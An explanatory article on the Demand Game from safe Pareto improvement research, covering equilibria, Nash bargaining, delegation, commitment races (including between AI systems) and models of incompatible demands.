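# The Demand Game: how incompatible demands lead to conflict, and what it means to remove the conflict

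## Background: payoffs, equilibrium and the gains from agreement

The Demand Game is a small mathematical model of bargaining. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates it with two countries that want the same desert and fight a war if both send armies to claim it. Understanding the model takes only a few ideas from game theory, the study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what other parties choose. This section introduces those ideas through a dispute over grain.

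### A payoff table

Ana and Ben are neighbours with ten sacks of grain to divide. Each privately writes down how many sacks to ask for, then both reveal their requests. If the requests add up to ten or less, each neighbour gets what they asked for, and any leftover sacks rot. If they add up to more than ten, the neighbours go to court, and legal costs leave each with the value of one sack. Ana can ask for 10, 6 or 4 sacks, and Ben can ask for 6, 4 or 0. Each cell of the table lists Ana's result first.

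| | Ben asks for 6 | Ben asks for 4 | Ben asks for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana asks for 10** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Ana asks for 6** | 1, 1 | 6, 4 | 6, 0 |
| **Ana asks for 4** | 4, 6 | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |

This is a complete game, with two players, a set of actions for each, and a pair of payoffs for every combination of actions. Game theorists call each combination an outcome. A payoff, or utility, measures how much a player wants an outcome, for whatever reason. Here one sack counts as one unit, but any unit would do. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, compare payoffs to degrees on a temperature scale. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change that player's preferences. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in such rescaling and in the names of the actions.

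### Removing bad actions

Ben always does better by asking for 4 than by asking for nothing. If Ana asks for 10, they go to court and he earns 1 instead of 0. If she asks for 6 or 4, he earns 4. One action strictly dominates another when it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. A rational player never chooses a strictly dominated action, so we can remove the last column.

Ana had some reason to ask for 10 while Ben might ask for nothing, because she would then get everything. With that column removed, asking for 10 always leads to court and a payoff of 1, whereas asking for 4 always brings her 4, so her top row is removed too. This second step assumes not only that Ben is rational but also that Ana believes he is. The reduced game is what remains once no action is strictly dominated.

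| | Ben asks for 6 | Ben asks for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana asks for 6** | 1, 1 | 6, 4 |
| **Ana asks for 4** | 4, 6 | 4, 4 |

### Equilibrium

Dominance cannot narrow the choice further, because each neighbour's better action now depends on what the other does. Ana does best to ask for 4 if Ben asks for 6, and for 6 if he asks for 4. These are her best responses, and Ben's are the same.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others'. John Nash defined it in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which uses the phrase "equilibrium point". Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, check for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at once. Two cells of the reduced game pass this check, the one where Ana asks for 6 and Ben for 4, and the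 one where Ana asks for 4 and Ben for 6. Both are *pure* equilibria, meaning that each player settles on a single action.

A third equilibrium involves chance. A player who follows a mixed strategy picks an action at random, with fixed probabilities, so the other player compares expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose Ben asks for 6 with probability p and for 4 otherwise. Asking for 6 gives Ana an expected payoff of 1 × p + 6 × (1 − p), or 6 − 5p, and asking for 4 gives her 4 for certain. The two are equal when p is 2/5. Ana is then indifferent between the two demands, so she can randomise too, and if she also asks for 6 with probability 2/5, Ben is indifferent as well. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. Each player's probability depends entirely on the other's payoffs, which Turocy and von Stengel describe as the least intuitive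 aspect of mixed equilibria.

In the mixed equilibrium, each neighbour asks for 6 with probability 2/5. They therefore both ask for 6 and end up in court 16 percent of the time (2/5 × 2/5), even though each has reasoned correctly.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Some games have more than one, and the grain game has three. Holt and Roth report that people's behaviour quickly settles into equilibrium in some laboratory games, while in others equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long the experiment runs.

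### Better for everyone

Both neighbours prefer every other outcome of the reduced game to going to court. A change from one outcome to another is a Pareto improvement if it leaves no player worse off. Most writers also require that at least one player gain; Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a strict Pareto improvement. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is a strict Pareto improvement on it.

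When both ask for 4, two sacks rot. That outcome is not Pareto-optimal, because Ana could have had 6 without Ben getting less. The 6–4 and 4–6 divisions are both Pareto-optimal. The corner of the first table in which Ana takes all ten sacks and Ben gets nothing is Pareto-optimal too, so Pareto-optimality does not imply fairness. It also does not determine who should have the 6, since switching between 6–4 and 4–6 always leaves one of them worse off.

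### The bargaining problem

If the neighbours can talk first and sign a contract, they are no longer limited to the requests in the table. They can agree on any division of the ten sacks, or on a lottery between divisions. They now face a bargaining problem, which consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The *feasible set* contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement would produce. The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs they get if they fail to agree, here (1, 1). Together they can get 10 by agreeing and 2 by going to court, so agreement offers a joint surplus of 8. Both want the surplus, and their interests conflict only over the split, which is how they divide it.

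Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for choosing the split. Write d₁ and d₂ for the disagreement payoffs and v₁ and v₂ for the payoffs under an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, no worse than disagreement for either side, that maximises

(v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂),

the product of the two sides' gains. Nash derived the product from general conditions. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture notes, lists four:

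- No other feasible agreement is better for both sides.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff.
- Rescaling a player's payoffs rescales that player's result and changes nothing else.
- Striking out agreements that the rule would not have chosen anyway does not alter its choice.

Only the product rule satisfies all four.

For Ana and Ben the rule gives 5 sacks each, a gain of 4 apiece over going to court. If Ana had a better lawyer and would come out of court with 3 sacks, the surplus would shrink to 6, each side would gain 3, and the division would be 6 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Ana would get an extra sack because she would do better in court, even though neither of them goes there. The gains are equal when the good works like money, which each side values at the same steady rate. They are unequal in Nash's own barter example, where Bill gives Jack a book,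 a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigns to these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Each number is on its owner's private scale, so the difference doesn't show that Bill did better.

The formula recommends a division but does not describe how bargainers reach one, or whether they do, because it contains no offers, refusals or deadlines. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) note in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that theories of this type leave the procedure "unmodeled". Nash also idealised the bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences.

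The outcome of bargaining depends on the procedure. In one model, the two sides take turns making offers, and after each refusal the talks may collapse for good. Osborne shows that as the chance of collapse shrinks towards zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution. The grain game with every possible request allowed is a different procedure, known as the Nash demand game, and it does not single out one outcome. Anbarci, Rong and Roy state in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution* that every division on the Pareto frontier (the set of agreements where neither side can gain without the other losing) is an equilibrium of that game, and so is the outcome in which both sides demand the maximum and get only their disagreement payoffs.

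### Delegation and commitment

Parties to a bargain, the principals, often have representatives bargain for them, though the principals live with the outcome. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the representatives are government commissions in one case and robots in another. A principal delegates because the representative has better judgement about the game, so the natural instruction is a loose one, such as "do the best you can for me". Ana might back it with a fee proportional to the sacks her representative wins. Default play is what the representatives do under such instructions, and the principals may have little idea in advance what it will be.

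Instructions can also serve as commitments. A player makes a binding commitment by giving up, in advance, the freedom to act otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes how Hernán Cortés burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his outnumbered soldiers could not retreat, and made sure the Aztecs saw him do it. A commitment works by changing the other side's best response, so the other side has to know about it. If Ana can bind herself to asking for 6, and Ben learns of this before he writes his slip, his best response is to ask for 4.

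Talk alone rarely achieves this. Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often commit themselves to hold out for a given share, because an opponent can dismiss a "final offer" as bluster unless the bargainer would really prefer to carry out the threat. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this difficulty by assuming that the instructions are public and that the representatives must follow them as if under contract.

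When instructions are public and binding, principals can also make commitments that depend on what the other side commits to. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 2 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so default play gives both players 2. Suppose both principals submit the instruction "cooperate if the other side's instruction is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both representatives then cooperate, and both principals get 3. A principal who switches to any other instruction faces a defector and gets at most 2. The pair of instructions is therefore a Nash equilibrium and a Pareto improvement on the default.

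Results known as folk theorems extend this considerably. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) summarise them in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, suitable commitments can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure alone. In the reduced grain game, each player can secure 4 by requesting 4, so Ana and Ben could support the 6–4 division, the 4–6 division or any lottery between the two.

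Because of that abundance, nobody in the grain game knows what outcome an agreement would replace, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma dominance fixes the default. A fair coin toss between 6–4 and 4–6 is worth 5 to each neighbour and keeps them out of court, but if Ana expects her representative to get 6, and Ben expects the same of his, both will turn it down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the same point about Chicken, a similarly structured game in which each player wants the other to swerve. They add that asking the players what they expect may not help, since each has a reason to claim confidence in the outcome that favours them.

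### Risk and uncertainty

The difficulty of this problem depends on what the principals know about their representatives. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a person can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Suppose Ana and Ben both know that their representatives will play the mixed equilibrium. They then face a 16 percent risk of going to court, and default play has an expected payoff of 4 for each. The coin toss is worth 5 to each, so both should sign.

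Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals are uncertain how their representatives will play. The principals delegated because they were unable or unwilling to analyse the game themselves, and theorists have no agreed method for predicting which of several equilibria the players will reach. Without probabilities, Ana cannot work out what default play is worth to her, so she cannot tell whether it is better than the coin toss. She can still prefer a new arrangement to default play if it is at least as good for her however the representatives might behave, and better in some cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave no principal worse off than default play would have done.

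## The Demand Game: its story, payoffs and equilibria

Oesterheld and Conitzer built the Demand Game on a story about two neighbouring countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, with a thinly populated desert between them. Neither cared about the desert until geologists found oil there. Now each would like to annex it but worries about the war that would follow if both demanded it.

Each country has to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. That makes four possible actions:

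- DM, "Demand with Military": send the army to take the desert.
- RM, "Refrain with Military": give up the desert, but build defences around the country's present territory.
- DL, "Demand with Leader": raise no army, and send only the country's leader to claim the desert.
- RL: neither claim the desert nor raise an army.

Each parliament appoints a commission to choose among these actions and tells it to "make whatever demands you think are best for our country". Alice leads Aliceland's commission and Bob leads Bobbesia's. The parliaments are the principals and the commissions are their representatives. In the table, Aliceland chooses the row, Bobbesia chooses the column, and Aliceland's payoff comes first.

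| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the top left quarter, both countries have armies. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't say who gets the desert in that case, but the payoffs are those of an even split.

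In the top right and bottom left quarters, only one country has an army. That country finds out that its neighbour is defenceless and can invade, even if it chose RM and raised its army for defence. The invader gets a payoff of 5 and its neighbour gets −5. In the bottom right quarter, neither country has an army, so two competing demands do not lead to war.

### Why both countries arm

If Bobbesia plays DM, Aliceland gets −3 from DM, 0 from RM, and −5 from either unarmed action. If Bobbesia plays RM, Aliceland gets 2 from DM, 1 from RM, and −5 from either unarmed action. If Bobbesia plays DL, Aliceland gets 5 from either armed action, 1 from DL, and 0 from RL. If Bobbesia plays RL, Aliceland gets 5 from either armed action, 2 from DL, and 1 from RL.

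In all four cases, the lower armed payoff is greater than the higher unarmed payoff, so each armed action strictly dominates each unarmed action. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Bob.

In the grain game, Ana could rule out asking for ten sacks only after ruling out one of Ben's requests. Alice can reject the unarmed actions without predicting what Bob will do, because they are worse for her whatever he does. She needs to believe that he is rational only to predict that he will arm too.

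The argument does not depend on how bad the war is. Oesterheld and Conitzer first published the game in the proceedings of a conference in May 2021, with a payoff of −5 for war, the same as for an invasion. With that payoff, DM no longer strictly dominates the unarmed actions, because it only ties with them when the opponent plays DM. RM still strictly dominates them, because a country that has defences and refrains never ends up at war. The December 2021 draft gives war a payoff of −3, and the equilibrium probabilities in the later journal version fit −3 and not −5.

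### Two pure equilibria and a mixed one

Without the unarmed actions, this is the reduced game:

| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither remaining action dominates the other. Alice does best to refrain if Bob demands (0 instead of −3) and to demand if Bob refrains (2 instead of 1). The pure equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which only one country demands. The country that demands would drop from 2 to 1 by refraining, and the country that refrains would drop from 0 to −3 by demanding. War and mutual restraint are not equilibria, because in each case either country would do better by changing its action alone.

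For the mixed equilibrium, suppose Bob demands with probability q. Alice's expected payoffs are then

- from demanding: −3 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 − 5q
- from refraining: 0 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − q

The two are equal when q is 1/4. Alice should demand if she thinks Bob is less likely than that to demand, and refrain if she thinks he is more likely to. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium both sides demand with probability 1/4.

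In this equilibrium, the probability of war is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Each country has a 3/16 probability of getting the desert because it alone demands it, and the probability that neither demands it is 9/16. Each country's expected payoff is (−3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 9) / 16 = 3/4.

Both would do better with mutual restraint, which gives each of them 1. The difference of 1/4 comes from the risk of war. If both countries measure their payoffs in the same unit, every outcome of the reduced game except war gives them 2 in total, while war gives them −6. War therefore leaves them 8 worse off, and a 1/16 chance of it lowers their expected total by 1/2, or 1/4 each. Of the sixteen outcomes in the full table, only war is not Pareto-optimal. Even an invasion is Pareto-optimal, because no other outcome gives the invader as much as 5.

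One could object to the assumption that the parliaments cannot predict default play. The two countries are in identical positions, so perhaps the parliaments should expect their commissions to behave identically, which happens only in the mixed equilibrium. Default play would then be worth 3/4 to each country, and the parliaments could agree on mutual restraint. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this point in a footnote. They reply that they made the game symmetric only for simplicity, and that in many games it is unclear which equilibrium the players should choose.

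The reply is more convincing for disputes in general than for this table, where the symmetry is hard to ignore. But a small change breaks the symmetry. Suppose a lone demand brings Bobbesia 3 instead of 2, because it needs the oil more. The two pure equilibria remain. In the mixed one, Bobbesia still demands with probability 1/4, because Aliceland's payoffs determine that number, but Aliceland now demands with probability 2/5. So the country that wants the desert more demands it less often than the other does, and its expected payoff falls to 3/5. Symmetry is no longer a reason to expect the mixed equilibrium, and it would take some confidence in the theory to predict this behaviour from two real commissions.

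### What the unarmed actions are for

Since rational commissions always arm, twelve of the sixteen cells never occur when the representatives choose for themselves. These cells still matter because the principals could produce them by giving their representatives binding instructions.

The top left and bottom right quarters of the full table differ only where both sides demand. Armed sides then go to war and get −3 each, while unarmed sides come to no harm and get 1 each. In both quarters, a lone demand gives 2 to the side that makes it and 0 to the other, and mutual restraint gives each side 1.

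Alice and Bob can't reach this quarter on their own. If they promised each other to stay unarmed, each could get 5 by breaking the promise but at most 2 by keeping it, so the parliaments need to enforce it.

Enforced disarmament would prevent the war, but it would also determine what each country gets. If only the unarmed actions are available, DL strictly dominates RL, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0 against a demand and 2 instead of 1 against restraint. Both commissions would therefore send their leaders to claim the desert, and each country would get 1. A parliament that expected its commission to win the desert outright, for a payoff of 2, would refuse to sign. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposed arrangement also keeps the armies at home, but it changes the commissions' goals so that they treat a clash of leaders as if it were a war.

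The Demand Game's unarmed outcomes are no better than its peaceful armed ones, so the unarmed half adds only a harmless substitute for war. In other games, the dominated actions also increase the total payoff. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries disputing a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim the whole passage or only the unowned part, either by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one country claims the whole passage, it provokes international outrage and gets −10, while the other gets 10. Announcing a claim to the unowned part is better than claiming the whole passage by either method, whatever the other country does.

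With the claims to the whole passage removed, each country gets −10 if both use navies and 2 if both make announcements. If only one uses a navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both countries instead claimed the whole passage, one by navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1, for a total of 7. The best outcome they would reach by default totals 5. A lottery could give one country the 8 with probability 2/3 and the other country the 8 with probability 1/3, with −1 going to whichever country doesn't get the 8. The first country would then get 5 on average and the second would get 2. Compared with (5, 0), the first would be no worse off and the second would gain 2. The countries can hold this lottery only if they bind themselves to actions that neither would choose alone.

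### Three similar games

Two rational players also do badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there dominance makes the bad result predictable. In the Demand Game, eliminating dominated strategies leaves four possible outcomes, only one of which is bad for both players.

The Demand Game contains a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both countries will demand the desert and only have to decide whether to bring an army. If both bring one, each gets −3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Bringing an army is the dominant choice, but when both do, they are worse off than if neither had. War would be certain if these were the only options, but each country can also refrain from demanding the desert, so war is only a possibility, and the parliaments can't tell how likely it is.

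In an interview on Filan's (2023) podcast about AI risk, Oesterheld discussed the common reaction that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma should just talk and set up some means of enforcement. He largely agreed that this is possible in real life. Without enforcement, the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium. Enforcement adds others, and mutual cooperation is the natural choice among them because the game is symmetric. But in a less symmetric game, enforcement may create many equilibria that favour different players, who still have to settle on one. The Demand Game has this problem even without enforcement, since its two pure equilibria favour different countries. Binding instructions add more equilibria. Each country can guarantee itself 0 by playing RM, so suitable instructions could support any division of the 2 units that gives neither country less than 0.

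Chicken is much closer to the reduced Demand Game. In the version that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use, a player gets 5 for daring while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and −9 if both dare. The corresponding payoffs in the Demand Game are 2, 1, 0 and −3. Both games rank the outcomes in the same order, so Chicken also has two pure equilibria and a mixed one. The games are not isomorphic, because rescaling and shifting the payoffs of one cannot produce those of the other. Their mixed equilibria therefore differ, and in this version of Chicken each player dares with probability 1/6.

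More importantly, Chicken has no unarmed actions. Its players have only Dare and Swerve, with no other pair of actions that could replace these and end harmlessly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that adding one action can improve the outcome. They let Player 2 also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for Player 2, so Player 2 never concedes by default. But conceding raises the total payoff from 6 to 8. If Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 units, they get 5 and 3, which is better than the 5 and 1 they get when Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves.

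But an action that nobody would choose doesn't help anyone predict the outcome. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) compare Chicken with and without an extra dominated action. Both versions have two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of choosing among equilibria "unsolved and probably unsolvable".

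The third game has a confusingly similar name, the Nash demand game. It comes from Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) and is the grain game with every possible request allowed. In the simplest case, which *Reasonable Nash demand games* (2021) calls "divide-the-dollar", the players each demand a share of a dollar, and both get nothing if their demands are incompatible.

If Ben demands 30 cents, Ana's best response is to demand 70. Demanding less would leave money unclaimed, and demanding more would leave her with nothing. The same reasoning works for any other amount, so this game has infinitely many pure equilibria, whereas the Demand Game has two.

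The equilibrium in which both players demand everything holds because a player who faces such a demand gets nothing anyway and so cannot gain by backing down. The Demand Game has no such equilibrium. Each country loses 3 in a war and nothing by yielding, so if Alice were sure that Bob would demand, she would yield. Two rational commissions go to war only if at least one of them is unsure or wrong about what the other will do.

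Anbarci and colleagues describe Nash's method for narrowing down the equilibria of his game. He blurred the line between compatible and incompatible demands, for instance by making the players slightly uncertain about how much there is to divide. As the blur shrinks to nothing, only the Nash bargaining solution survives as an equilibrium. The method requires that players can change their demands by small amounts, so it does not apply to Alice and Bob, who can only demand the desert or give it up.

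### What the model leaves out

Alice and Bob choose once, simultaneously, and cannot talk beforehand. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the commissions cannot make further commitments or delegate the task. The dominance argument depends on these restrictions. If the same two commissions met every year, one might stay unarmed in the hope that the other would too, and arming would no longer be the obvious choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that removing strictly dominated actions becomes implausible when players can make commitments or play repeatedly.

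Once both armies have marched, each country gets −3 and the game ends. Other models of incompatible demands allow for recovery after a clash. In one by Anbarci and colleagues, an arbiter may impose one side's demand; otherwise, both sides make new demands in the next period.

The commissions have no private information. Both know every number in the table, including how much the other country wants the desert and how much it would suffer in a war. The model therefore excludes wars that begin because one government underestimates its neighbour's army or bluffs about its own.

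The Demand Game also has no partial demands. The only possible claim is to the whole desert, so a commission cannot make war less likely by asking for a little less. The size of a demand does matter in an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both commit before either has checked, their demands total 120 percent. They would have avoided conflict by demanding 50 percent each. In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, the risk of a complete breakdown grows as the demands move further apart.

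## How both sides come to make incompatible demands

In the Demand Game, a rational commission yields if it is sure that the other side will demand the desert. For a war to start, each side must either expect the other to yield or be unable to yield itself. Economists and political scientists have described several ways this can happen. Some apply to Alice and Bob without any change to the game, while others require features that the game leaves out, such as secrets or a second chance to concede.

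### Two good outcomes and no shared reason to choose one

Alice and Bob would each be content with the pure equilibrium in which the other country yields. Alice does best to demand the desert if she is more than 75 percent confident that Bob will yield, and the same holds for Bob. If both are that confident, they both demand the desert and go to war. Each wrongly expected the other to yield, but neither reasoned badly, and neither could have discovered the mistake from the payoff table.

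The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often solve such problems using information that is not in the payoffs. Two friends who lose each other in a strange town may both walk to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that stands out and that each player expects the other to notice. Precedent, geography and custom can all create focal points.

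Suppose that Aliceland's geologists found the oil, while herders from Bobbesia have grazed the desert for centuries. If both commissions think that discovery settles the matter, Aliceland demands the desert and Bobbesia refrains. If both think that long use settles it, Bobbesia demands the desert and Aliceland refrains. But if Alice goes by discovery and Bob goes by long use, and each assumes the other sees things the same way, both send armies and war is certain. With no focal point at all, they would have been safer, since in the mixed equilibrium they go to war only one time in sixteen.

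Symmetry can help players coordinate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, note that players in identical positions can look for an outcome that treats them identically, such as the toss of a fair coin that both can see. If heads means that Aliceland demands and Bobbesia refrains, and tails means the reverse, each country expects (2 + 0)/2 = 1, which is as good as mutual restraint and better than the 3/4 it gets in the mixed equilibrium. Unlike mutual restraint, the coin toss needs no enforcement, because once the coin has landed, the loser would get −3 instead of 0 by demanding, and the winner would get 1 instead of 2 by refraining.

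People sometimes settle disputes this way. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars between their families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He contrasts this with the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but he doubts anyone thought of proposing it, and it would have broken too many conventions to work.

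Talking first can help two commissions avoid a war. If Alice announces that she will demand the desert and Bob believes her, he will refrain, which gives her good reason to do as she said. But Bob can make the same announcement, and then they must again choose between two outcomes, now with their pride involved. The coin toss avoids this problem because neither side controls the result. They still have to agree to it, though, and like Ana and Ben, they may refuse if each expects to win outright.

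### Racing to commit

Dutta (2023) explains in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* that Schelling also saw bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to commit to a favourable position and convince the other that it cannot retreat. Retreat is difficult because it harms the side that retreats. For instance, a leader who breaks a public promise may lose the next election.

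Dutta (2011) gives an example from India in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. The campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about the contents of an anti-corruption bill, and neither could be sure beforehand which way public opinion would swing. Hazare's movement then attracted unprecedented support, so he would have lost credibility with his many supporters if he had backed down. The government had less sympathy to lose, and it gave way.

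That dispute ended in agreement because only one side turned out to be tightly bound. An example from the Center on Long-Term Risk shows what happens when both sides are. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100, the systems share it equally if neither locks anything in, and conflict destroys all of it. A system that waits and then finds that the other has locked in a demand of 60 accepts the remaining 40.

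| | B locks in 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a game of Chicken. If B locks in its demand with probability q, A expects 60 × (1 − q) from locking in and 40 × q + 50 × (1 − q) from waiting. The two are equal when q is 1/5. In the mixed equilibrium, each system locks in with probability 1/5, so both lock in 4 percent of the time. Each expects 48, instead of the 50 it would get from an equal division.

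The conflict depends on the delay between one system making a commitment and the other verifying it. If each system could see the other's commitment at once, the slower one would see a demand of 60 and settle for 40, and nothing would be destroyed. With a delay, both can commit, each believing it is first. Neither system can solve this alone by waiting to check, because the other may lock in its own demand in the meantime.

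### Why not promise to back down?

An obvious fix is to make the commitment conditional. A could instruct its successor to demand 60 but withdraw the demand if it finds that B has made an incompatible commitment. If B does the same, both withdraw, and they can share the resource equally.

But B can now do better by making an unconditional demand of 60. A's successor then withdraws, and B gets 60 instead of 50. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AI systems might anticipate this and keep their unconditional commitments for fear of being exploited. In the table, a demand with a promise to back down has the same payoff as waiting, so the choice between a firm and a soft instruction is the same game of Chicken. A does even worse by promising to give way to any demand, since B might then as well ask for 90.

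A could remove B's incentive to lock in a demand for 60 by giving way only some of the time. Suppose A's successor yields to that demand with probability r and otherwise holds out. B then expects 60 × r from locking in, which is less than 50 if r is below 5/6. A must therefore accept a chance of more than one in six of conflict with any opponent that is already firm. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how many such opponents there are and whether they can see A's policy before they commit.

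The fear of exploitation has limits too. Kambe (2013), in *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining*, analyses a negotiation over a dollar in which one player may be a "chicken type" who yields at once to a clashing demand. If nobody yields, each player pays a cost, and in the simplest version they then settle on the terms of the more modest demand. The order of moves matters a great deal. When only the second player might be timid, and the probability of this is below one half, the first player does not try to take advantage. A greedy opening demand would tempt a second player who is not timid to undercut it, and the first player stands to lose more from this than to gain from exploiting a timid one.

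The demands can clash when the first player is the one who might be timid. If the chance of timidity is 20 percent, a timid type would accept anything, and the bargaining cost is below 11 cents, then by Kambe's formulas the first player asks for about 56 cents and the second for the whole dollar. The second player has already seen the opening demand, so they need not worry about being undercut. Demands also clash when the players announce them simultaneously.

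All of this assumes that a clash destroys some of the dollar but leaves most of it to divide. Kambe points out that if incompatible demands destroyed the whole dollar, the chance of facing a timid opponent might change nothing unless that chance were quite large. A player is therefore most tempted to exploit an opponent's offer to back down when a failed attempt would destroy little of the dollar.

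### Commitments that may not hold

Bargainers often cannot tell in advance whether a commitment will hold. Vincent Crawford built the first formal model of this problem in 1982. In Dutta's account, each side announces a demand and only afterwards learns the penalty it would suffer for backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each side either sticks to its own or accepts what the other has offered. In the tractable version, the penalty is either zero or so high that a side facing it would never back down, and each side knows only its own penalty.

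Dutta's 2011 paper restates the result with fewer assumptions. Let q be the probability that a side finds itself unable to retreat. For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the demands are incompatible and the sides lose everything with probability q². In an early draft of the paper, each side asks for a share of (1 + q)/2. If q is 0.2, both ask for 60 percent and lose everything 4 percent of the time, as in the AI example. If q is 0.9, both ask for 95 percent and lose everything 81 percent of the time, so each gets 9.5 percent of the total on average. Neither side can do better by changing only its own demand, because a demand compatible with the other side's 95 percent would get it at most 5 percent.

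When commitments are likely to hold, there may also be equilibria in which the demands are compatible. When q is below one half, however, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. If the demands are compatible and one side raises its demand slightly, that side gains if it alone is unable to retreat, and loses if both are. When q is small, the second event is much rarer than the first, so raising the demand is worth the risk.

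In Crawford's model, neither side knows how firmly the other is bound. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that the sides can disagree even without this secrecy. As Dutta describes their model, each side can use a device that holds it to its demand with a fixed probability and otherwise forces it to back down. Both sides then demand everything, and disagreement is always possible.

Dutta objected in the early draft that the device is strange. It is easy to think of something that prevents a retreat, such as a public promise, but much harder to think of something that compels one whatever the other side does. If Bob has just backed down and Alice is free to choose, she will want to stick to her demand.

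In Dutta's own model, conceding is always a choice, and both sides learn both costs before deciding whether to concede. If the costs can only be zero or prohibitive, disagreement survives, even when the two sides are certain to face the same cost. It can vanish if every cost in between is also possible and the sides observe the costs with a very small error. Under these conditions, no equilibrium contains disagreement when both sides face the same uncertain cost. When the costs are independent, disagreement disappears if high costs are likely enough. Their distributions must stochastically dominate the uniform distribution, which means the chance of exceeding any given cost is at least as great as if all costs were equally likely.

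This is because a greedy demand strengthens the opponent's commitment. Suppose the total is 100 and Bob loses 30 if he backs down. If Alice demands 60, Bob can back down, take the remaining 40 and end up with 10 after the loss, which is better than nothing. If she demands 80, backing down would leave him with −10, so he holds out. When both sides would lose the same amount by backing down, the side that has asked for clearly more either has to back down or ends up in a conflict. Each side therefore wants to have made the smaller of two clashing demands, so no pair of clashing demands is stable. The argument depends on the small observation error. Without it, several outcomes are possible once the demands have clashed, and Dutta gives an example in which disagreement returns.

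How reassuring this result is depends on the kind of commitment. The penalty for breaking a political promise varies with how far the politician backs down and with the mood of the voters, so the version with intermediate penalties seems to fit. A successor agent that cannot depart from its instructions is closer to the version in which backing down either carries no penalty or is impossible, and in that version disagreement persists.

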